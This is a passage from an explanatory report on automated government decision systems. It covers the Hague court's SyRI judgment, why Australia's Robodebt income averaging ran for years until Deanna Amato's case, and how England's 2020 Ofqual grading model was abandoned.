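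The remaining question was proportionality, which the court framed as a "fair balance" between the law's purpose and its intrusion on private life. The judges drew on three principles from European data protection law: people should be able to find out how an organisation uses their data (transparency), the organisation should collect data for a specified purpose (purpose limitation), and it should use no more data than that purpose requires (data minimisation). In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), a case about how British police kept fingerprints and DNA profiles, the European Court of Human Rights had said that a state pioneering a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. The Hague judges applied this idea to SyRI, although the Netherlands did not claim to be a pioneer.

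### How secrecy counted against the State

The two sides disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants described a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, a technique in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data. The State replied that SyRI only compared existing facts using "a simple decision tree". At paragraph 6.49 the court said it could not tell whether the State was right, because the State had disclosed neither the model nor its indicators and had offered no other information that the judges could verify. The State said it had withheld these details because people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

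The judges accepted ministers' statements to Parliament that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, and they rejected the claim that the legislation allowed agencies to collect data at random. But they also considered that the legislation defined a risk model broadly enough to cover deep learning, and that agencies could adjust the model or develop new ones. A truthful account of current practice would therefore not have settled whether the law contained enough safeguards.

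The State also said that its inspectorate had validated the model and that experience had shown the indicators to be reliable. The court could not confirm either statement. It also could not see how someone could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the system had produced it (paragraph 6.90). People whose records had passed through SyRI without a hit could not check whether the agencies had been entitled to process their data.

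Secrecy mattered most in the judges' reasoning about discrimination. At paragraph 6.93 they said that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily unlawful. But the system combined large amounts of data with risk profiles, so it might unintentionally link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. Without seeing the indicators and the model, the court could not tell whether the State had dealt with this risk. Analysts checked the software's hits, but the court found this insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret (paragraph 6.94).

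The court could not find the interference necessary and proportionate because the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Paragraph 6.95 of the judgment leaves the government a way to keep a model confidential, since it required the legislation to provide either insight into the model and indicators or other legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it. Confidential inspection by an independent body might have been enough, though the judges did not say so.

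Loomis bore the burden of proof, so gaps in the evidence weakened his case, whereas in the Dutch case they weakened the State's once both sides agreed that there was an interference. The SyRI claimants could also read all of the legislation they were challenging, while Loomis was challenging one use of a formula he could not see.

### Nobody checked the combined data

The range of data SyRI could use was a problem as well as its secrecy. The court found it "hard to imagine" any personal data that fell outside the 17 categories in the legislation (paragraph 6.98). The intended safeguard was that each body in an alliance had to decide whether the project needed the data it was supplying.

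But each body assessed only its own records. A housing file may reveal little by itself and much more when linked to debt, tax and education files. No one had to consider whether the combined set was proportionate to the project's aim, and no independent body reviewed it before the minister gave approval.

The State pointed to the steering group, but the group's advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate had a seat on the group, could take part in a SyRI project itself, and supplied the analysts who made the final selection. The State did not explain how it separated these roles.

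The Dutch government had not carried out a separate data protection impact assessment (a structured study of the risks to people's privacy) for each SyRI project. It argued that one assessment of the legislation as a whole was enough. That assessment dated from before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the judges could not tell whether it met the GDPR's standard.

These findings did not make all data-matching unlawful. The State cited earlier rulings by the Central Appeals Tribunal, a high court for social security cases, that had allowed agencies to link files when choosing whom to inspect. The Hague judges did not disagree with those rulings, but the earlier cases involved limited data and used risk profiles based on objective criteria, whereas SyRI could draw on a much wider range of data and its criteria were unknown.

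### What the claimants did not win

The court struck down only the provisions specific to SyRI, which were Section 65 of the act and a chapter of the decree that implemented it. It left in place Section 64, a broader power, so public bodies could still form alliances and share data to combat fraud.

The claimants had also asked the State to disclose the models it had used in two projects. The court said they could seek the models through a separate administrative procedure, and that the State did not have to publish a model just because the legislation behind it was unlawful (paragraph 6.115). It called the request to destroy all SyRI data too general, and too dependent on individual circumstances for a collective case (paragraph 6.117). Because Wieringa's and Februari's claims were inadmissible, the court could not order the State to stop processing their own data.

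The judges also left several legal questions open. Because they had found a breach of Article 8, they saw no need to decide whether SyRI broke specific GDPR rules, including the one on automated decisions. They also did not rule on the claimants' arguments about the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. They found a risk of discrimination but did not find that discrimination had occurred.

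The case took a little over 22 months, from the summons on 27 March 2018 to the judgment. The court ordered the State to pay costs of €3,250.51, of which €1,900.50 was for lawyers. It calculated the lawyers' share from a fixed scale, at €543 a point, so the award is a poor guide to what the case cost. A coalition with a litigation project could cover any costs above the award, but a single benefit recipient would have found that much harder.

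### Criticism of the ruling

Because the judges reviewed the legislation, the public learned almost nothing about what SyRI had done. The judgment does not show how many people the software flagged wrongly or whether it favoured some groups over others. The claimants could hardly have won any other way, since the State held the evidence about the system itself. But a ruling based on missing safeguards leaves the government free to add safeguards and try again, and the government soon proposed a wider data-sharing law.

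Appelman and colleagues think the court should also have decided whether the interference was "in accordance with the law". This requires legislation to be clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities will use it, and to protect them from arbitrary power. The judges considered the question unnecessary because the legislation failed the necessity test anyway. Appelman and colleagues object that leaving it out lends the secrecy some legitimacy, by treating it as a defect that the government can repair. Rachovitsa and Johann, in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, also support examining this ground, because they expect digital welfare systems in general to struggle with basic requirements of legality and protection against arbitrariness.

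A second objection, from Appelman and colleagues, is that transparency is only a precondition for the real question of whether the government may treat people in this way at all. A fully published model could still direct investigators to poor neighbourhoods on weak grounds. They also regret that the court treated discrimination as a transparency issue under Article 8 instead of applying Article 14, which prohibits discrimination, because this suggests that a technical fix could solve discrimination. The criticism is fair, but the judges would have struggled to rule on actual discrimination without the model or any figures on whom it had flagged.

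Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who sits on the editorial board of NJCM's journal, are less critical of the court. They find it slightly strange that the court used GDPR principles to interpret a 1950 treaty when it could have applied the GDPR directly. They also point out that the court wrongly assumed Article 8 protects personal data at least as well as EU law does. Article 8 protects less, since a phone book entry is personal data under EU law but need not interfere with anyone's private life. They doubt that the error matters in practice and consider the reasoning solid overall.

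No higher court has reviewed that reasoning, because the government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. The government probably lost little by giving up SyRI, since the system seems never to have found much fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius expect that another fraud-detection system could survive a similar challenge if the State were more open about how it worked.

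## Why did Robodebt run for more than four years, and what ended it?

Critics had explained Robodebt's main fault by the end of 2016, and finding it did not require seeing inside the software. Officials did not disclose legal advice, some of it given before the scheme began, that the method did not fit the law.

Robodebt ran until November 2019 largely because officials treated each successful challenge as a problem with one person's file. When someone appealed and won, Centrelink recalculated that debt and went on averaging other people's income. When someone sued, it tried to cancel the debt before a judge could rule. This failed in Deanna Amato's case because Centrelink had already taken money from her. By then the government's senior lawyers had advised that income averaging alone could not prove a debt.

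### How averaging produced a debt

In the earlier example, averaging assigned A$1,000 a fortnight to someone who had stopped work in December and had no pay during 13 fortnights on benefit. Suppose the first A$104 of earnings in a fortnight does not affect the benefit, each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduces it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 reduces it by 60 cents. The person was entitled to the full payment, but the averaged figure gives the following result:

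- Reduction for earnings between A$104 and A$254: A$150 × 0.50 = A$75.00
- Reduction for earnings above A$254: A$746 × 0.60 = A$447.60
- Supposed overpayment: A$522.60 a fortnight, or A$6,793.80 over 13 fortnights

The software often spread income over the period of employment that the employer had reported to the tax office, rather than the whole year, according to the royal commission's overview of the scheme, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. If the employer in this example had reported July to December, the software would have found no debt. But employers could report the full financial year instead, and many people's pay varies within any period. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

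Amato was one of those students. She worked for a café in 2011–12 and began full-time study in February 2012. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which both sides accepted for her court case, sets out the calculation. Centrelink divided her annual pay of A$24,811 by 366 days and multiplied the result by 14, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight. It used this figure instead of the income she had reported, and concluded that she owed A$2,924.28, plus a penalty of A$291.10. The supposed overpayment exceeded the A$2,882.20 in benefits she had received for those months, because Centrelink had included a fortnight for which it never paid her.

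When officials eventually obtained records from her employer and bank, they found that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$3.81 in another. It had also failed to pay her A$482.83 for the missing fortnight.

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

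The department had reason to expect errors. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The differences could favour either side, but a method that was wrong so often was a poor basis for sending people bills.

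### Two legal faults

The Social Security Act allows averaging for certain kinds of income, such as some lump sums, and officials had occasionally used it for wages when a recipient confirmed that their pay was regular. Robodebt averaged wages without evidence that they were regular.

This was the first legal fault, because the Act bases benefits such as Amato's on what a person earns in each fortnight, and an annual total cannot show that without evidence of steady pay. In Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), Amato's barristers called the averaged figures speculative. They also noted that the department instructed officers to disregard the income a person had originally reported unless someone had verified it. The averaged figure needed no verification. Officers therefore set aside the only evidence they had of what the person had earned in each fortnight.

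The second fault was that Robodebt moved the burden of proof onto the recipient. Under the Act, officials had to establish that a debt existed before they demanded payment. Under Robodebt, the government instead asked people to explain a discrepancy, and treated the averaged figure as correct if they did not. Amato's barristers argued at paragraph 18 that no legislation allowed this.

It was also a heavy burden, because the letters could cover wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. In trials in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond.

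The department usually defended averaging as a "last resort" that it used only after giving people a chance to provide better information. An agency does need some way to deal with people who don't answer, but their silence is not evidence of what they earned. The department could instead legally require employers and banks to provide records. In Amato's case it did so only after she had sued, and her employer replied within a week.

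The 10% penalty had a similar weakness. Officials could add it if someone had failed to provide information that the law required, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. Robodebt's first letters were not formal legal notices, so people who ignored or never received them had not broken any duty to respond.

### The advice left out of the Cabinet papers

Human Services administered benefits, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation and policy behind them. When Human Services proposed the scheme in late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 a Social Services official strongly advised against the proposal. The following month Human Services told ministers in a brief that legislative change would be needed. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed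 the brief on 20 February and agreed that the departments should develop the proposal, including any change in the law.

Eleven days later, a draft for Cabinet said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and said the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

The royal commission did not believe officials had found a lawful alternative in those few weeks. The Cabinet proposal still involved 866,857 reviews, and its estimated savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have thought the plan had fundamentally changed. Asking Parliament to authorise averaging would also have been difficult, because the law would have had to change the rules for benefits people had received years before.

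The royal commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people the royal commission had referred, reached narrower conclusions. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials as they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

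### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

In 2016 and 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some Robodebt decisions that relied on averaging. In one ruling, on 8 March 2017, the tribunal held that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. Human Services could have appealed to the tribunal's higher tier. It also had an agreement with Social Services to refer rulings that raised significant questions of law or policy, as these plainly did.

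The department did not appeal the March ruling. Officials followed the tribunal's directions in each case and obtained better evidence about that person, but they kept using averaging for others. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, which made them easier to ignore. The department's national manager of appeals later accepted at the royal commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct.

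Each of these recipients won, but the department could comply with every ruling without changing the system. The secretary of Social Services had a statutory duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but his department showed little interest in them until mid-2018, when Human Services referred one to it. The tribunal member who decided that case had relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. After the referral, Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice.

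In a draft delivered in August 2018, the firm advised that officials could not determine a person's benefit by averaging income that employers had reported to the tax office. Social Services paid the invoice but never asked for a final version or acted on the draft. Robodebt continued for another 15 months. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance social security rulings that reached significant legal conclusions.

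### How the Ombudsman's report helped the government

In early 2017, after weeks of press reports about false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt on his own initiative. The royal commission considered the investigation one of the best opportunities to end the scheme, because it covered whether the scheme complied with legislation.

Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. They then asked one of its authors for a new opinion. She wrote that officials could rely on averaged income as a last resort, but cited no legislation or court ruling to support this. The royal commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

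When the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis for averaging, Social Services at first sent only the new advice. But Human Services had given the Ombudsman the 2015 ministerial brief, which referred to legislative change, so his staff asked again. On 1 March, Social Services sent both opinions and said that Human Services had since adjusted the process to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the original proposal had already included that step.

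The Ombudsman therefore had two conflicting opinions and a weak explanation of why they differed. He also had a letter from the secretary of Social Services assuring him that the scheme complied with the legislation. The secretary had not checked this himself. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight and decided not to question the scheme's legality in his report.

The report, published in April 2017, criticised many practical problems but concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the available information". That qualification mattered because Centrelink could average the information it held without error and still get the wrong answer for the person concerned. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

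Officials had deceived the Ombudsman, but he could have done more with what he had. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading him. It referred neither Wilson nor Withnell to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some key admissions in its investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

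A second opportunity came in February 2019, when the Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. Renée Leon, who had become secretary of Human Services, objected that it might influence a pending court case and told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". He removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised her department that averaging could not establish the debt in that case, but Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

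### Madeleine Masterton's case

Madeleine Masterton, a nurse in Melbourne, applied to the Federal Court for judicial review on 4 February 2019 with Victoria Legal Aid's support. Human Services recalculated her debt five days later.

On 27 March the Australian Government Solicitor advised in a draft that Masterton had good prospects of success. Her pay had been irregular, so averaging could not show what she had earned, and the legislation did not allow officials to assume that it could. Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, an exchange in Parliament, records that Senate inquiries could not obtain this advice, which emerged only through the royal commission.

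Human Services used other evidence to reduce Masterton's debt to nil, hoping that this would end the case, rather than defend averaging in court and get a ruling. Courts are generally reluctant to decide a dispute once there is nothing left to resolve, so cancelling the debt might have avoided a ruling that affected other people's debts. The royal commission called this approach disingenuous.

It also rewarded people for suing. A former general counsel of the department told the royal commission that Masterton's sworn court statement had made her account of her past income more credible. Commissioner Catherine Holmes responded that some other people would have had "an ice cube's chance in hell" of getting their debts erased, according to InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023). She described the department's approach to questions about legality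 as "hunker down and wait to be sued".

Masterton's case did more damage to Robodebt than the earlier tribunal rulings had, although she did not get a ruling on averaging. Alongside its draft advice, the Australian Government Solicitor suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, about the scheme as a whole. The department then took five months to prepare and deliver the request.

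### Why Deanna Amato's case could not be ended the same way

Amato did not know that Centrelink thought she owed anything until it had taken her tax refund. She had moved house in 2014, after which she no longer received benefits and did not have to update her address. Centrelink wrote to her old address in 2017 and kept writing there after one letter came back marked "return to sender". An officer rang her on two consecutive mornings in February 2018, got no answer, and raised the debt within an hour of the second call. In September, Centrelink took her whole refund of A$1,709.87. Her accountant told her about it the following January.

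When Amato called Centrelink, an officer removed from the debt calculation a fortnight for which Centrelink had never paid her, but left the averaging in place. She went to Victoria Legal Aid, which filed her case on 6 June 2019.

The department again tried to remove the dispute. It obtained her records in July, set aside the debt on 21 August, and repaid the money a week later. It told her that she had owed A$1.48, which it would waive. But the government had held her refund for almost a year, so she was also claiming interest. Her barristers cited earlier tax cases to argue that she could still recover interest after the government had repaid the principal. To rule on the interest, the court would have to decide whether the government had taken her refund lawfully, which depended on whether averaging could establish a debt.

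Amato's claim for A$92.06 in interest kept the legal question open, and the government's own legal advice had made the case very hard to defend. On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the same period. On 11 October a barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

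Human Services was slow to act on this advice. Leon received the Solicitor-General's opinion on the day it arrived, but the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of it until 29 October, and Social Services did not receive it until 7 November. According to Robert's diary, he told Leon on 8 November to stop using the tax data to raise debts. Leon recalled advising Robert to apologise and admit the error, and said Robert replied that the government would "double down". The royal commission thought he had probably used those words, but meant that the government would look for other ways to recover debts, not that it would keep averaging.

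On 19 November, Robert announced that Centrelink would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Carney (2019) mentions an internal Centrelink email about the change from the same day. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the following Monday, the government wrote to the court to concede the main points in Amato's case. The hearing had been due the week after.

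Justice Jennifer Davies made the consent orders on 27 November, declaring that the averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed the debt, and that the demand for payment was invalid. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes a passage calling the conclusion that she owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". The government also accepted that the penalty was unlawful, as was the notice it had used to take her refund. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Robodebt is ‘Unlawful’, Federal Court rules* reports that the government had to pay her interest and legal fees.

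The court never heard the government defend averaging, though some press reports described these orders as the judge's findings. The orders settled only Amato's case, but the same reasoning applied to anyone whose debt depended on averaging alone. A class action had begun on the day of Robert's announcement, and refunds followed in 2020.

### Why warnings had so little effect inside government

The royal commission attributed Robodebt's survival partly to the demand for savings. Officials knew that ministers wanted savings, and the government had already counted on A$4.772 billion from the scheme across several budgets. People who questioned averaging were therefore also questioning whether the government would receive those savings.

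The commission also described a reluctance to pass on bad news. After the 2015 trials, staff drafted a brief for Kathryn Campbell, then secretary of Human Services, but Withnell decided not to send it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to Campbell directly in January 2017. The commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns.

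That same month an acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging, which Human Services had never obtained. The commission found that Campbell stopped this work because she worried that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful. It also found that she decided the department should not receive a critical report that the consultancy PwC had almost finished. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which examined only certain events, concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

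Dividing responsibility between two departments made it easier to avoid the legal question. Human Services ran the scheme, while Social Services held the legal advice against it. Social Services did not normally share such advice unless another department asked, partly because officials worried about losing its confidentiality. The royal commission doubted this reason was sound, since the right to keep the advice confidential belonged to the government as a whole.

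The commission thought some officials had not known the scheme was unlawful. Two of the Human Services employees who developed the idea, neither of them a lawyer, had misread a provision that allows averaging in specific circumstances. The commission was more critical of senior officials who had reason to doubt the scheme but did not seek independent advice.

Robodebt also lost money. The royal commission estimated that it saved A$406 million but cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of about A$565 million. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

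### What outside critics could do

Academics and lawyers identified the problem early. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, although he recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought of the government, "They can't possibly have done that." Carney's 2018 article influenced a tribunal member and helped to prompt the Clayton Utz advice. But officials did not have to respond to a critic's argument, or even to a legal opinion they had paid for that agreed with it.

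The barrister Peter Hanks had the same experience when he presented a paper criticising Robodebt at an administrative law conference on 20 July 2017. While Hanks was speaking, a Human Services lawyer in the audience emailed summaries to the department's chief counsel, who sent a summary to Campbell that evening. The department still did not seek outside advice. Two years later Hanks was one of Amato's barristers, and the government had to answer his arguments in court.

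The online campaign #NotMyDebt and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, were among the groups that tried to get ministers and officials to listen. In December 2016, ACOSS wrote to the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, that averaging produced false debts and that people could not easily obtain old income records. Tudge improved parts of the online system and required a manual step before staff used averaging, but he did not change the method or the burden on recipients. The royal commission concluded that he wanted to make the system easier to use, but also to repair its public image without exposing its basic features to scrutiny.

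Public attention could still encourage people to go to court. Amato said that finding out how many others were suffering was a big reason she brought her case.

Victoria Legal Aid could force the government to respond, but it needed clients who were willing to sue and whose claims would survive if Centrelink cancelled their debts. It could not make the government defend averaging at a hearing, and neither Masterton nor Amato obtained a contested judgment. Amato also had to be prepared to lose, and she told Victoria Legal Aid that it had been "incredibly hard to decide to take on the federal government".

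## What stopped England's exam-grading algorithm within four days?

The government abandoned England's grading model because pupils and parents rejected its results, and because a hurried attempt to save it with a new appeals route failed over a weekend. Lawyers had threatened judicial review, but nobody had yet filed a claim.

A-level pupils all over England got their grades on the same morning, many with a university place at stake, whereas Robodebt demands had reached people one at a time over several years. The government also had a replacement ready, because schools had already submitted their own grade for each pupil.

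### How the model set a grade

Ofqual described its model as standardising the schools' grades, but in all except small classes the model replaced them. It predicted how many pupils at a school would get each grade, then gave out the grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the pupils. The technical report by Ofqual sets out the formula, which exam boards applied to each grade in each subject at each school:

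P = c + r × (q − p)

- P is the predicted share of this year's pupils who get that grade or a higher one.
- c is the share of the school's past pupils who did so, over three years for A levels.
- q is the share of this year's pupils who would do so if they progressed from their earlier results at the national rate.
- p is the same estimate for the school's past pupils.
- r is the share of pupils whose earlier results are on record, using either the past or the current figure, whichever is lower.

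For A levels, "earlier results" meant GCSEs. For GCSEs, it meant tests taken at the end of primary school.

Suppose 10% of a school's history pupils in past years got an A or A*. Their earlier exam results suggested that 12% would, the earlier results of this year's pupils suggest 14.5%, and 80% of this year's pupils have earlier results on record. The model adds 0.8 × (14.5 − 12), or 2 percentage points, to the past 10% and predicts that 12% of this year's pupils will get an A or A*, which is three pupils in a class of 25.

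The top three pupils in the ranking get an A or A*, but the fourth does not, however good her work is. Better work could help her only if her teachers ranked her higher for it, and then one of the top three would lose the grade. Finally, exam boards adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could move pupils near a boundary up or down, again without considering their work.

In an example from Ofqual's report, the calculation gave a U, or ungraded, to the pupil ranked last of 35 at one school because four of the school's 89 past pupils had got a U.

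### Why small classes and private schools did better

Percentages are of little use for predicting the results of three pupils, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured size by the harmonic mean of that year's entry and the school's past entries, an average that stays low if either number is low. Pupils received the school's own grades if the mean was below 5 and the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, the boards combined the two. A class of 8 at a school with 24 past entries has a harmonic mean of 12, which gave the school's grades a weight of 30%.

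Pupils benefited from this exemption because schools' grades were usually higher than the model's. It helped private schools most, since they tend to have smaller classes, but it also helped pupils taking less popular subjects. In Latin, 72% of schools and colleges fell below the lower threshold, compared with 9% in mathematics. The share of Latin pupils getting an A or A* was almost 20 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics.

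Ofqual published the share of A-level grades at A or A* for each type of school:

| Type of school or college | 2019 (%) | 2020 model (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

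Ofqual had expected generous grades in small classes. It considered marking larger classes down to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to the pupils in them. In a written statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) admitted that it had known private schools would benefit and had found no solution. It argued that private schools would have had a greater advantage without the model, if every school's own grades had stood. That may be true, but the published figures compared 2020 with 2019, and private schools had gained most between those years.

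### How many grades fell, and how accurate they were

The model set 39.1% of A-level grades, roughly 280,000, below the grade the school had submitted. Most of these were one grade lower, but 3.3% of all grades fell by two and 0.2% by three or more. The model raised only 2.2% of grades.

Ofqual tested the model by predicting the 2019 results and comparing them with pupils' actual grades. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade, after Ofqual excluded schools with fewer than ten entries. Only 12 of 22 GCSE subjects reached that level, partly because GCSEs have more grades and Ofqual had less past data for them.

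"Within one grade" is a low standard for a pupil who needs a B and gets a C. The accuracy figures also assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly. Ofqual pointed out that human marking is imperfect too, and that the model predicted the exact grade about as often as an ordinary examiner's marking produces the same grade as a senior examiner's. But these pupils had no exam scripts that someone else could mark again.

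Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, illustrated the difficulty when MPs questioned him on 2 September. The Education Committee's transcript, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), records his example of 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would do badly on the day and miss it. Without an exam, the model had to choose which 200 would miss it, though all 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A-grade pupils.

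### The case for the model

Without the model, the schools' grades would have raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. The model held the share to 27.6%. The year before, the share had changed by about one percentage point. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. They knew some pupils have a bad day in the exam, but they couldn't know which.

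Ofqual's better argument was that standardisation made grades fairer between schools. Some schools had graded much more generously than others, so without standardisation a pupil's grade would have depended partly on how optimistic their teachers were. Higher grades would also have disadvantaged the following year's candidates in competing for the same university places. Ofqual added in its written statement that pupils with A and A* grades in poorer areas did relatively better under the model than they would have on their schools' grades alone. In Ofqual's consultation, 89% of respondents had supported the proposed aims of standardisation, and the teaching unions had backed the approach.

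The model could get the national total about right and still give individuals the wrong grades. Holding down grade inflation meant that some pupils had to get lower grades, and which pupils did depended partly on their school. Strong pupils at schools with weak past results were especially likely to be marked down. Ofqual knew this and estimated that about 0.2% of grades were anomalous. It considered adding rules to correct them in advance, but its legal advice was that any such rules would be arbitrary, so it left these cases to appeals.

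The government had also intended to offer pupils another remedy, an exam in the autumn. Taylor told the Education Committee that this had seemed a fair offer in the spring. But schools stayed closed and nobody arranged for universities to admit people late, so by July the exam was no longer a reasonable alternative.

### Warnings before results day

Ministers knew about the main complaints before pupils made them. Ofqual had preferred to hold exams with pupils sitting further apart, or to delay them. It advised ministers in writing on 16 March that moderating schools' estimates fairly for every pupil would be "challenging, if not impossible". Julie Swan, its director for general qualifications, told MPs that a paper for a group of ministers on 1 May warned of widespread dissatisfaction. A briefing for the prime minister's office on 7 August covered the risks to exceptional pupils and improving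 schools, and the effect of schools, including private ones, entering few pupils for a subject.

In July, the House of Commons Education Committee had asked Ofqual to publish the model in time for others to examine it, and had doubted that the appeals process would be fair or accessible. Ofqual had released a film and factsheet describing the approach but held back the precise details until results day. It told schools in a July letter that some of them could otherwise have worked out their results early. Michelle Meadows, its research director, said it had held back essentially the algebra and the definition of a small class. Outsiders therefore could not calculate how much the exemption would favour private schools until pupils had their grades.

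The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, had offered to help, but the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, said the society felt Ofqual's conditions were too stringent for it to do so. Meadows told MPs that one of Ofqual's ten external advisers sat on the society's education policy group. One adviser inside the process cannot replace statisticians who can criticise a model publicly before anyone uses it. Ofqual had already identified the anomalies and the small-class problem itself, so earlier publication would have told ministers little new, but it would have given the public time to object.

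### From Scotland's reversal to England's

Scotland also used moderated grades and issued its results first. After protests that the moderation had penalised poorer communities, its government restored the teachers' grades. Ofqual was confident that its model did not have this fault. Williamson, England's education secretary, responded to Scotland's reversal by announcing that pupils could appeal using their results in mock exams, the practice papers that schools set. Ofqual had advised him that this was extremely risky because it was unclear how to do it within its legal duties. When Ofqual began drawing up the rules, it found that few pupils had taken a full set of mock papers under exam conditions.

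Pupils received their A-level results on Thursday 13 August and protested over the next few days. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old pupil, had started a petition before results day, and in that time it passed 225,000 signatures.

**Friday 14 August.** Parfitt-Ford's lawyers sent Ofqual a pre-action letter.

At about three in the afternoon on Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published rules for mock appeals. It had agreed them with the Department for Education and, as Taylor understood it, with Williamson's office. Under the rules, a mock result could not raise a pupil's grade above the one the school had submitted, because the head teacher had already signed that grade off as the most likely one. That evening Williamson rang the chief regulator, Sally Collier, and said the rules were not government policy. She told him the board had made the decision and she could not reverse it. He then rang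 Taylor, the board met at about ten, and Ofqual took the rules down.

On Sunday 16 August, Parfitt-Ford's lawyers asked for documents about the withdrawn rules. The Association of School and College Leaders, which had supported moderation, now wanted the schools' grades to stand, as in Scotland. After talks with Williamson that day, Ofqual's board decided in the evening to drop the model.

Williamson announced the change at four o'clock on Monday 17 August. Pupils would keep the calculated grade if it was higher than their school's. The decision also covered GCSEs, whose results were due later that week.

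### The legal letters

Parfitt-Ford attended a comprehensive school in west London and was pleased with his results. He worked with the law firm Leigh Day and Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology. His good grades helped the campaign because the government could not have ended his complaint by correcting them, as Centrelink had tried to do by correcting Masterton's and Amato's debts. But it might have questioned whether he had enough at stake to sue.

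The Good Law Project, a non-profit that brings cases on public issues, sent a separate letter on behalf of six pupils who had lost grades. Dickens's Schools Week article *From all Bs to Es* describes one of them, Michael. His school had submitted three Bs, but the model gave him three Es, and he missed his first choice of university.

Both letters argued that Ofqual had exceeded its legal powers. Legislation requires it to ensure that grades reliably indicate knowledge, skills and understanding, and to promote public confidence in qualifications. The lawyers said that grades based on a school's history did neither. Ofqual could have answered that it also had to maintain standards from year to year, and that ministers had directed it to prevent excessive grade inflation. But each day of protest made it harder for Ofqual to claim that the model promoted public confidence.

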